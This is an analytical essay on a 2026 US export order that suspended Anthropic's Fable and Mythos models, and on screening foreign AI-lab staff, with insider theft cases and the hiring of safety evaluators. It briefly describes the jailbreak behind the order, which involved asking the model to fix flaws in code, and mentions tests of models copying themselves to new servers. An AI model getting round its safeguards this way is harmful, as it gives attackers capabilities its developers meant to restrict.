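Two days later Amazon told the government that its researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable, a way past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

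At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its central demand, which Bloomberg obtained and News Times (2026) reproduces, was that Anthropic get a licence before sending either model to any country or releasing it to any foreign person, "wherever located". Lutnick expressly included deemed exports, so the order covered foreign engineers in Anthropic's own offices. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

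Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter used the export rules' definition of a foreign person, which leaves out permanent residents. The order therefore applied to a British engineer on a work visa but not to a Chinese-born engineer with a green card. Some reports described the order as limiting the models to American citizens, which is slightly wrong.

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, within hours. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its earlier ID checks would not have solved the problem, because they covered only some customers and a driving licence does not normally show whether its holder is a citizen.

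### Why the government acted

Officials and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts. In his letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what those users might do with the models.

White House adviser David Sacks blamed the jailbreak. He wrote on X that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw Fable, and that the administration had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said defenders did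 this every day with other models.

A third explanation is that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes this to one person familiar with the matter. Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how the White House had heard of it. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the order. Officials may still have suspected it, because they don't always tell a company what intelligence they have.

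Anthropic and the White House disagree about how much notice the company had. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that a source familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier word of a national security threat. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. Relations were already bad after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose and the administration labelled it a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the same administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness.

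None of these explanations depends on anything Anthropic's foreign staff had done. A jailbreak is useful to outsiders, who have only the guarded version of a model, and an American criminal can use one as easily as a Chinese spy. Barring foreign engineers did not repair the safeguards and may have removed some of the people who could. The order seems to have covered the staff because export law defines foreign persons broadly and Lutnick used the whole definition.

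Anthropic's later tests make the case for the nationality rule look even weaker. The company found that several less capable models could identify the software flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's report, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated attack. One of the models tested was Kimi K2.7, from Yang Zhilin's Chinese company, Moonshot AI. If the tests are right, a hacker in Beijing could get the same help from a Chinese model. But the tests cover only what Amazon reported. Officials may have worried that the next jailbreak would give access to much more of Mythos's capability, and testing the old one could not rule that out.

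### The legal basis for including staff

The order had a stronger legal basis for some of Anthropic's staff than for its customers. The department had not normally counted typing questions into a model as an export, and treating the exchange as a release of the model's technology is "a considerable stretch", according to the law review essay. But giving an engineer direct access to the weights probably does count as a release. A court might therefore have struck down the worldwide ban on customers but upheld the part that kept foreign engineers away from the weights.

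Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to people of every nationality. In a report carried by Dawn, Reuters quoted an export control expert who said the department had never before used its 2018 power over emerging technologies in this way. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls.

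### Reactions to the order

Other companies quickly saw that the same thing could happen to them. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) relays a report by The Information on a weekend message to staff from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon said OpenAI had argued forcefully to the government that nobody can keep a lead in AI without recruiting talent from every country. He also said the company was still working out what the order meant for everyone else. OpenAI had commercial reasons to welcome a rival's trouble, so its objection is better evidence of real concern than Anthropic's protests.

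According to Just Security, The Information also reported that officials had earlier floated barring all foreign employees of American AI laboratories from the most advanced models. Industry objections kept this out of an executive order on AI that the president signed on 2 June. Staff who had heard about the proposal could easily have seen the letter ten days later as the same policy introduced by other means.

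More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions. They objected mainly to losing a defensive tool and were not speaking for foreign engineers. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. Politicians in France and Britain treated the episode as proof that their countries relied too heavily on American AI.

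### How the restrictions ended

The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the exemption, which does not exclude Chinese nationals. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion and found appropriate safeguards, but he reserved the right to change his mind.

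The second letter left the controls on Fable 5 unchanged, as Mayer Brown (2026) also notes. For four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic needed no licence to use the version with fewer safeguards, but needed one for the safer version meant for the public. This makes little sense if the department's main worry was Anthropic's foreign staff. Officials may instead have wanted to get a defensive tool back to trusted organisations quickly while Anthropic repaired the public product.

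On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had trained an additional filter, which by its own figures blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also flags harmless programming requests more often.

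Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The commitments it published do not include new vetting of foreign employees or limits on what they may see, though there may have been private assurances. On the public record, the government settled the dispute, which had locked out foreign staff, without asking Anthropic to change how it treated them.

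### What the order shows about foreign staff

The order affected a workforce that includes many foreigners, though nobody has published how many. On the first night, Albergotti (2026) suggested in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that applying the same rule to every company might make it illegal to develop the most advanced models at all, because so many foreigners work on them. This is slightly overstated, since a company could apply for licences. But with one application per employee, a laboratory might have to file hundreds while those employees waited.

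Just Security cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure can't be used as the share who would lose access under such an order, because it includes naturalised citizens and permanent residents, who are not foreign persons, and apparently Americans who studied abroad. The share of staff on temporary visas must be smaller and probably varies a good deal between companies and teams.

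The shutdown did not test how well Anthropic could work without its foreign staff. It lasted at least 14 days for Mythos and 19 for Fable, the company's other models remained available, and its senior technical staff spent much of their effort negotiating with the government. A short interruption might delay a project by a couple of weeks, whereas a permanent ban would lead people to look for other jobs, and that damage would take months to appear.

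The episode is even weaker evidence about Chinese-origin researchers in particular. Lutnick's letter applied equally to Canadian and Chinese engineers on the same kind of visa, and it did not cover Chinese-born citizens or permanent residents. A comparison like those in the difference-in-differences studies, of how many Chinese and Indian engineers left Anthropic before and after 12 June, would cancel out the order's common effect because both groups were under it. It would pick up only any additional fear among the Chinese engineers.

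Lutnick named China as a danger, and a Chinese national would probably have found it hardest to get a licence if the order had lasted, so there is reason to expect some additional fear. But nobody appears to have surveyed Anthropic's staff or counted those who left because of the order. Someone who started looking for another job in June might not have moved until the autumn.

### Since June

According to DW, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, a restriction that affected customers. An administration official told Axios that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release. Neither step singles out foreign employees, but a laboratory now has reason to fear that a dispute over safeguards could again end their access.

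Five Democratic senators asked the administration in August whether it would use export controls again to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They also asked how it would avoid disrupting the work of foreign employees whom it had judged not to be a risk. The only examples of intervention they gave were the Anthropic order and the limits on GPT-5.6.

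Another presidential document, a national security memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic letter, points towards judging employees individually. It directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their most advanced models, and listed personnel vetting as one form of help they could offer. Just Security proposes that companies match the depth of vetting to the harm an employee could do. Companies would check only the immigration status of most staff and whether they appear on government lists. People who query unreleased models or run tests for biological or cyber risks would face questions about their contacts abroad, and the few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face the closest scrutiny.

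This test would be much fairer than a ban by nationality, because a Chinese engineer with no worrying ties could pass, but it would not affect everyone equally. The arms export rules, which Just Security offers as a model, treat regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their nationals as possible warning signs. An engineer who visits her parents in Nanjing every spring would show both signs, unlike a colleague from Lyon who visits hers. A company using the test would have to decide how much weight to give ordinary family visits. To check whether it had given them too much, it could compare the failure rates of Chinese-origin and other applicants.

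## Theft cases and the security gained by nationality screening

Vetting that is harder on Chinese-origin staff might still be worthwhile if it prevented enough theft. Some supporters of restriction doubt that any vetting is good enough and would keep Chinese nationals out of sensitive research altogether.

### The case for exclusion

The argument for nationality screening begins with China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work. In a letter to the energy secretary released on 23 June, Republican senators Mike Lee and Tom Cotton said the law obliges every Chinese citizen to cooperate on demand, wherever they live (Senator Mike Lee's office, 2026). On this view, an engineer's honesty offers little protection, because even an honest engineer may receive an order that is dangerous to refuse.

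Refusing is most dangerous for people with family in China. According to LatestLY, a larger group of Republican senators argued in January that even proper vetting is insufficient, given the legal duty and China's intimidation of people overseas. They also said that the Energy Department can't vet so many applicants, especially when China hides people's ties to the Communist Party, and that a complete bar is the only reliable safeguard. The point about intimidation is a serious objection to the case against screening, because vetting examines what someone has done so far and can't predict whether an intelligence officer will visit the person's parents next year.

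China also offers rewards through the talent programmes that worried the Justice Department and NIH. California Insider reports that prosecutors made allegations about such a programme in the case of Gong Chenguang, an engineer sentenced to 46 months in prison for stealing secrets about detecting nuclear missiles.

A theft from an AI company could be unusually damaging. Someone who copies the weights of a leading model takes years of work at once, and the company can't undo the loss. An employer might reasonably turn away many harmless people to avoid even a small chance of such a theft.

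Cotton and Lee were writing about the national laboratories, the Energy Department's research centres, whose work includes AI and nuclear security. According to the senators, in the 2025 fiscal year Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits to the laboratories, held about 1,300 long-term research assignments and filled about 2,100 jobs. They also used the laboratories' shared facilities more than 5,000 times, including remotely, though one scientist may account for many of those uses.

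The two senators had introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act in March 2025. They said it would restrict access to the laboratories by nationals of adversarial countries, according to IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026). Senator Mike Lee's office complains in *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026) that Democrats on the Senate energy committee are blocking the bill.

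The senators' figures show how many Chinese nationals have access, but they don't measure theft. Cotton and Lee cited no thefts from a laboratory, and they asked whether Chinese nationals at the laboratories could reach controlled technology at all.

Their legal argument and the argument about relatives also apply to different people. A legal duty on Chinese citizens ends once someone becomes an American, but pressure on their relatives can continue. A ban on Chinese nationals would therefore exclude a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California and admit a naturalised American engineer with parents in Wuhan.

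### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese-born software engineer who joined Google in 2019, committed the best-documented insider theft at an American AI company. He worked on the systems that link thousands of AI chips into one supercomputer. According to The Wire China, he copied text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He started copying in May 2022, the same month he took a video call from the chairman of a Beijing start-up that needed a chief technology officer. He uploaded more than 14,000 pages in all, and prosecutors said 2,425 of them contained trade secrets.

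The secrets covered Google's custom AI chips and the software that makes them work together, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. They would help a rival build the machines that train large models, but they did not include model weights.

Google nearly caught Ding in early December 2023, when its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files. They suspected that he was planning to change jobs and poach colleagues. An investigator interviewed him by video, unaware that he was in China. The investigator closed the case after Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files.

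While Ding was away, his intern swiped his badge at the office to make him appear present. His laptop was connecting from an internet address in China, but nobody at Google compared the two records. Three weeks after the interview, an outsider told Google that Ding had pitched his own start-up to investors in Beijing. The company cut off his access within an hour and called the FBI about a week later, two days before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

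A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026, but in August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of the seven economic espionage counts and upheld the seven for theft of trade secrets (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Prosecutors had relied partly on Ding's application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he promised to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. In Chhabria's view, Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

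Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), and prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files to anyone. In September the judge sentenced him to a year less one day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

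The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes the remaining case as "serious but ordinary" theft. That is fair as a matter of law, but the distinction between espionage and theft matters less to an employer, because a Chinese start-up that used Google's designs would have hurt Google whether or not a government ministry was behind it.

A nationality rule might not have stopped Ding. He was in the last stages of getting a green card about a year after he joined, and he had it by the time of the trial. If he got it before May 2022, export law treated him like an American throughout the thefts, and a rule based on export law would not have restricted his access. A ban on all Chinese citizens would have kept him out, but discrimination law generally forbids applying such a ban to permanent residents.

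Ordinary controls could have stopped the theft at several points. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They had a reason to stress this, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Tighter permissions would have limited Ding's access, though he needed some of the documents for his job. Blocking uploads of work files to personal accounts would probably have done more.

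Monitoring is harder than it looks in hindsight. Google's software records about six million uploads and downloads a day, and a member of its security team testified that Ding's copying and pasting had removed the labels the software used to recognise confidential documents. But by December Google suspected Ding, and comparing his badge and laptop records would then have taken minutes.

### Secrets bound for other places

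In August 2025 xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued one of its first engineers, Xuechen Li. According to the complaint, as summarised in Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), Li sold about $7 million of company shares, resigned three days later, and admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets. xAI said he meant to take them to OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that xAI accused him of stealing its "entire code base", and that his lawyer accepted a temporary restraining order but worried that parts of it could force him to incriminate himself.

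xAI found the alleged copying in a routine security review after Li had left, according to PPC Land. He had allegedly deleted system logs and renamed files to hide it. The FBI was investigating him by February 2026, as an article on the website of the law firm Beck Reed Riden explains. In June a judge dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI for good, because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything or that its engineers knew he might have done so (Reuters' *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*). That ruling did not decide whether Li had stolen anything.

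Li is a Chinese national, so a ban on Chinese nationals would have kept him out of xAI. It would also have deprived the company of an engineer it valued enough to help him sell some of his shares. The alleged beneficiary of the theft was a company in San Francisco. The website Breached Company says Li has permanent residency in Canada, though its account has no official confirmation. If he does, the Commerce Department's export rules would probably have counted him as Canadian rather than Chinese. If there was a theft, an alert on bulk copying and an exit review moved to before his last day would have had a better chance of stopping it.

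The defendants in a third case, from February 2026, are three Iranian nationals. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged two sisters who had worked at Google, one as an engineer and one as an intern, and the engineer's husband. They allegedly stole secrets about the processor in Google's Pixel phones, and the charges include destroying evidence. Unlike a rule about China, a limit on copying would have applied to them because it covers everybody.

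Anthony Levandowski, a former Uber executive, took trade secrets from Google's self-driving car project. His theft had no link to China either. The judge called it the "biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen" and sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The US Department of Justice put the restitution at about $756,000, four times Ding's.

These few cases can't show whether Chinese nationals steal more often than anyone else. They suggest that money and a better job are common motives, and that the opportunity to copy files in bulk matters whatever the motive. A defender of exclusion could reply that the courts mostly see amateurs, since a professional spy would never have given a public presentation in Beijing. This is quite likely, but a professional would also be better at passing an employer's checks.

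### Counts of spies and where investigators looked

Larger counts also include only detected cases. Bill Hannas, a former CIA expert now at CSET, told GZERO Media that known thefts benefiting China number in the hundreds, and that American technology reached China by unknown or obscured means in tens of thousands of other cases. If he is right, the known cases are a small and possibly unusual sample. But nobody knows how many of the others involved an employee rather than a hacker, a front company or a legitimate purchase.

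The counts in the CSIS survey of Chinese-linked espionage and Andrew Kim's study of economic espionage charges also reflect where investigators looked. In 2020 the FBI's director said that nearly half of the bureau's active counterintelligence cases concerned China, according to California Insider. The counts can also be too low, because competent spies go undetected and an embarrassed company may dismiss a thief quietly.

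Even a generous reading of the FBI's figures gives a small risk per person. The director said in the same speech that the bureau opened a new China-related case about every ten hours, or about 876 a year. More than five million people of Chinese descent live in the United States. If each case had involved a different one of them, about 1 in 6,000 would have been investigated that year. The true share must be lower, since many cases concern companies or hackers abroad. However, the figure omits spies the FBI never noticed, and the risk is presumably higher among people with access to valuable secrets than in the whole population.

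An AI company could get better evidence from its own records. xAI found Li's alleged copying through a routine review after Li had left. If a company ran the same review on everyone who left and kept the results, it would eventually learn whether Chinese-origin staff took files more often than others. Reviewing only Chinese-origin staff would not show this, because the company would have no rate for other staff to compare.

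### One thief among a thousand

A fairly accurate screen can still flag mostly innocent people. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 employees, one of whom is a thief. Its screen, based on behaviour such as unusual copying, catches 80% of thieves and wrongly flags 5% of honest people. On average, it will flag about 50 honest employees (999 × 0.05 ≈ 50) and 0.8 thieves, so about one flagged person in 63 is guilty (0.8 ÷ 50.75 ≈ 1.6%).

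Nationality can also be used as a screen and compared with the first one. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 employees are Chinese nationals, and that each of them is four times as likely to be the thief as each of the other 800. The thief is then equally likely to come from either group. The chance of being the thief is 1 in 400 for each Chinese national and 1 in 1,600 for each of the others.

| Invented example | Behavioural screen | Ban on Chinese nationals |
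|---|---|---|
| People flagged or excluded | About 51 | 200 |
| Honest people among them | About 50 | 199 or 200 |
| Chance of stopping the thief | 80% | 50% |

The ban would exclude four times as many honest people as the behavioural screen and be less likely to stop the theft. It would also give honest people no way to clear themselves. Someone flagged by the behavioural screen can explain the copying and go back to work, although Ding's interview shows that a thief may explain it too.

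Supporters of exclusion can fairly reply that one theft may cost far more than losing many employees. In the example, the ban excludes about 400 honest people for each theft it prevents (199.5 ÷ 0.5 = 399), while the screen flags about 62 (49.95 ÷ 0.8). If a stolen model would cost the company $4 billion, the ban would be worthwhile as long as losing each honest employee cost less than about $10 million. That conclusion is not absurd, and the fact that most Chinese nationals are innocent does not refute it.

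A ban is worth less if the company has other defences. If limits on copying already stop nine thefts in ten, the ban prevents a tenth as many, and it is worthwhile only if each lost employee costs the company less than about $1 million. AI companies clearly value some researchers at more than that, as Li's $7 million of shares suggests. The example also assumes that the company has a thief. If it probably had none, the $1 million threshold would be lower still. The argument for a ban is therefore strongest at a company with poor security, but such a company could get more protection by fixing its security first.

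### Routes that stay open

A ban on Chinese staff would also leave a determined government with other ways in. Hackers don't need a job at the company and can use a password stolen from an employee of any nationality. An intelligence service can also recruit US citizens. The 50% in the example assumes that thieves don't adapt, but a service that could no longer place or pressure Chinese nationals would presumably spend more on approaching Americans with debts or grievances.

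Outsiders can copy some of an AI model's abilities from its public answers, a weakness that most trade secrets lack. In distillation, a developer sends a large model many prompts, records the replies and trains a smaller model to produce similar ones. The method is common and often legitimate, but American companies forbid rivals to use it on their models without permission. Urwin (2026), in *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*, reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of unauthorized distillation, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about such attacks.

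Distillation yields only an imitation of a released model, whereas an insider could take the weights of an unreleased one, or chip designs like those Ding copied. Companies therefore still need to guard against insiders. But excluding Chinese engineers is a questionable use of effort while a rival is querying the company's model millions of times.

### Technology control plans

The main alternative to exclusion is to match the checks on a person to the damage that person could do. Companies that handle export-controlled technology have done this for decades with technology control plans, which set out which staff may access controlled information and on what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, training, self-evaluation and personnel screening, which is the only one that concerns who the employees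 are.

In a July 2026 proposal in Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel want AI companies to adapt these plans. They recommend, among other changes, recording what employees ask a model and what it replies. A chip manufacturer can protect its designs by logging who opens which files, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. The records of model conversations would cover staff of every nationality. They would also create a new collection of dangerous answers that the company would have to guard.

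Vetting would become stricter as access increased. For the most sensitive jobs, they suggest borrowing from the government's security clearance guidelines, which consider foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. The company would use a detailed questionnaire and keep checking employees after hiring them. Continued checks partly answer the senators' objection that vetting can't foresee future pressure, especially if employees who report threats against relatives can expect help.

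Matching the level of vetting to each person's access also eases the base-rate problem. If only 20 of the 1,000 employees in the example can copy the weights, a screen that wrongly flags 5% of honest people will flag about one of them instead of 50. The company can then investigate that person properly, with an interview and a chance to reply. The senators' complaint that the Energy Department can't vet thousands of people is also a reason to reduce the number who need deep vetting. Giving fewer people access would also reduce the number of potential thieves of any nationality.

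### Government help with vetting

A company can't easily find out whether a job applicant has undisclosed ties to a foreign army. Intelligence agencies sometimes can, so Khawam and Schnabel put some hope in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave agencies 120 days to set up partnerships with willing AI companies, a deadline that fell in early October.

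Under the memorandum, the partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, alongside joint research, shared intelligence on threats and better protection for data centres. An agency could meet the deadline without vetting anyone. The memorandum also directs agencies to help companies resist distillation, so it evidently does not treat employees as the only problem.

Government vetting could make screening more accurate if agencies had information about individuals that employers could not get. It could also lend official authority to rumours. The agencies would probably not reveal their sources, and might tell the company only that they advised against giving someone access. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable against the government, so if an agency confused an engineer with someone of the same name, the engineer could not use the memorandum to demand a correction.

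### Who would fail a test of contacts

Khawam and Schnabel want most cases decided on contacts and conduct rather than nationality. The test they borrow from the arms export rules covers travel, personal contacts, and business and financial ties to the countries concerned.

Such a test would almost certainly still fall mostly on Chinese-origin staff. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 250 of a company's 1,000 employees are of Chinese origin and 80% of them regularly visit or call relatives in China, while 4% of the other 750 also have regular contacts there. The test would select 200 Chinese-origin employees and 30 others, so 87% of those under review would be of Chinese origin even though the company had not asked about anyone's ancestry.

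The test would still be better than a ban. Those 200 people would face questions instead of automatic exclusion. The 30 others, who might include an American with an undisclosed consulting contract in Shenzhen, would face the same questions. The test would also cover naturalised citizens, to whom the worry about relatives applies as much as to Chinese nationals. Some of them would reasonably see this as a loss, since a nationality rule would not have applied to them.

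The test's value for security depends on which contacts it counts. Family calls are so common among Chinese-origin staff that they barely help to identify a thief. Secret jobs and foreign companies are much rarer, and Ding had both. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023, raising money for the start-up that had hired him. An employer who asked everyone about outside work and checked the answers against travel and public company records would have had a good chance of finding this. A questionnaire alone would have been less useful, because Ding lied when an investigator asked.

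The test would probably have missed Li, who was allegedly headed for an American company. A company could give business and financial ties more weight than family ties, wherever the money comes from, and treat relatives abroad mainly as a reason to offer support against threats. This would reduce the burden on Chinese-origin staff without ignoring the danger that Cotton and Lee describe. It would not remove the imbalance, because people born in China are also more likely to have legitimate financial ties there, such as a flat in Shanghai or a share in a parent's shop.

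## The cost to AI safety evaluation

Even fair screening of applicants' contacts will keep some Chinese-origin people out of sensitive jobs and discourage others from applying. The harm to AI safety depends partly on how many of the people who test AI models for dangerous capabilities are of Chinese origin, and nobody appears to have published a count.

The closest available figures do not show how many AI safety evaluators are of Chinese origin. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on non-technical work, but it does not sort them by origin, and evaluators are only some of the 600. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, asked about 125 alignment researchers for details of their demographics and personalities. Alignment, which means getting AI systems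 to do what people intend, is a different specialism from testing for dangerous capabilities, so even a full breakdown of those researchers by birthplace would not show how many evaluators are of Chinese origin.

There is no good way to guess what share of AI safety evaluators took their first degrees in China. It could be far lower than the 57% among authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, because evaluators include virologists, chemists and hackers, who don't publish at machine-learning conferences, and some of their employers hire only citizens. Someone could make a rough count by looking up where people who have written evaluation papers took their first degrees. System cards, the reports that companies publish on a new model's abilities and risks, would be harder to use because they often name no individual authors.

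### Who may apply

Job adverts are the best direct evidence available. They show whom an employer excludes, though not whom it hires.

OpenAI advertised for a *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* to design and maintain its tests for severe risks, including the datasets and grading rules. Because the work might involve export-controlled information, OpenAI would consider only US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and asylees. The company's listing for a *Research Engineer, Preparedness (Biology/CBRN)* has the same restriction.

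This rule depends on immigration status, not Chinese origin. It admits a Chinese-born biologist with a green card and rejects a British one on a work visa, even though Commerce Department rules might let the British biologist see much of the same information without a licence. OpenAI seems to have chosen a simple rule instead of working out what each applicant could legally read.

Two other OpenAI safety adverts have no such restriction. The *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* leads attempts to get dangerous biological help out of a model, shapes the test questions and reviews the findings of outside experts who try the same for a reward. The *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* builds and tests safeguards against hacking. The lack of a restriction on the biosafety job is puzzling, because someone who reviews successful attacks will presumably read answers as dangerous as any the formal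 tests produce. OpenAI may check status later in the hiring process, so the adverts don't prove that visa holders get these jobs.

| Post | Who may apply | Clearance required |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical evaluations | US citizens, permanent residents, refugees, asylees | None stated |
| OpenAI, biosafety red teaming | No restriction by status stated | None stated |
| CAISI, AI research scientist | US citizens | None stated |
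| CAISI, lead for chemical and biological evaluations | US citizens | Current top-secret clearance |
| UK AISI, chemical and biological team | Possibly any nationality, with five of the last ten years in Britain | Developed Vetting, which the institute sponsors |
| METR, evaluation infrastructure | Visa sponsorship likely | None stated |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. CAISI's listing for a research scientist, *Apply on USAJobs*, requires citizenship, which excludes green-card holders but not naturalised citizens born in China. CAISI's *Biologist Lead Large Language Model Chemical Biological Security Evaluations* also requires a current top-secret clearance, as does a post CAISI advertised for testing how well models can hack. The clearance requirement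 probably narrows the field more than the citizenship rule does, because it excludes candidates who have never worked on classified matters, wherever they were born.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its British counterpart, puts successful candidates through clearance instead of requiring them to have it already. UK AISI's *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio* encourages people of any nationality to apply, although they need Developed Vetting, a high level of British clearance. Most posts in the institute's hacking team require lighter checks, according to *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*.

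Origin can still matter during vetting. The Alan Turing Institute in Britain asks applicants for a security research post that requires Developed Vetting to give both their current nationality and their nationality at birth. Outsiders can't tell how open these posts are in practice without figures on how many Chinese-born applicants pass.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. In its job listings, METR (2026) says it can probably sponsor a visa for an engineer to run its testing systems, and it promises not to discriminate by national origin. It is best known for testing what models can do unaided, such as copying themselves to new servers. Export control is probably less of an obstacle to this kind of testing than to work in biology.

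### The 2026 limits at NIST

In early 2026, managers at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, went beyond a citizenship rule for employees and told researchers that non-citizens could stay for no more than three years, counting time already served. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) reports that the managers put nothing in writing, and that scientists understood the limit to cover even green-card holders. The limit could affect several hundred people. Reviews would start in late March with people from "high-risk" countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

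NIST told a local news site that it wanted to minimise risk to the nation. Rich McCormick, a Republican congressman, argued more broadly that the United States risks "educating our competitors" by training scientists who go back to China (quoted in Boulder Reporting Lab, *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears*, 2026). House Science Committee Democrats (2026) demanded that NIST halt the changes until Congress could consider whether they were necessary.

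On 6 March the acting director emailed staff that there was no explicit ban on any nationality and no time limit. But managers had already shortened some contracts and had not restored them. An anonymous source told Boulder Reporting Lab that several foreign researchers were "nevertheless leaving NIST as soon as they can". Anyone who left after the email even though their contract had not been shortened would be a good example of a chilling effect, but the source did not say how many were in that position.

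These reports concern physics and measurement laboratories, and none mentions anyone at CAISI. CAISI's advertised federal posts already required citizenship, so a limit on foreigners would mainly have affected any who came by other routes. CAISI offers guest-researcher arrangements but has not published how many of its guests are foreign.

A senior NIST scientist told Physics Today that managers had advised hiring a US citizen, having the foreign researcher train the new hire, and then getting rid of the foreigner. The scientist thought this treated people as interchangeable. It would also require the foreign researcher to stay long enough, and care enough, to do the training.

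### How the field could lose evaluators

Formal exclusion is the best-documented way that AI safety evaluation could lose Chinese-origin scientists. Just Security predicts that companies will close weapons-related tests to Chinese nationals, and OpenAI's job adverts exclude a wider group. The number of people affected is unknown. If no qualified Chinese visa holder wanted these jobs, the restriction has not yet harmed safety evaluation.

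Nobody has measured how many eligible people decide not to apply. A Chinese-born green-card holder might misread "US person" as "citizen", or worry that an application would invite questions about relatives. An employer could investigate this cheaply by running the same advert with and without a sentence explaining who qualifies, then comparing the applications. For now, there is little evidence beyond a prediction by Maya Miklos, an American graduate student in Boulder, who told Physics Today that NIST would find it harder to recruit even US citizens.

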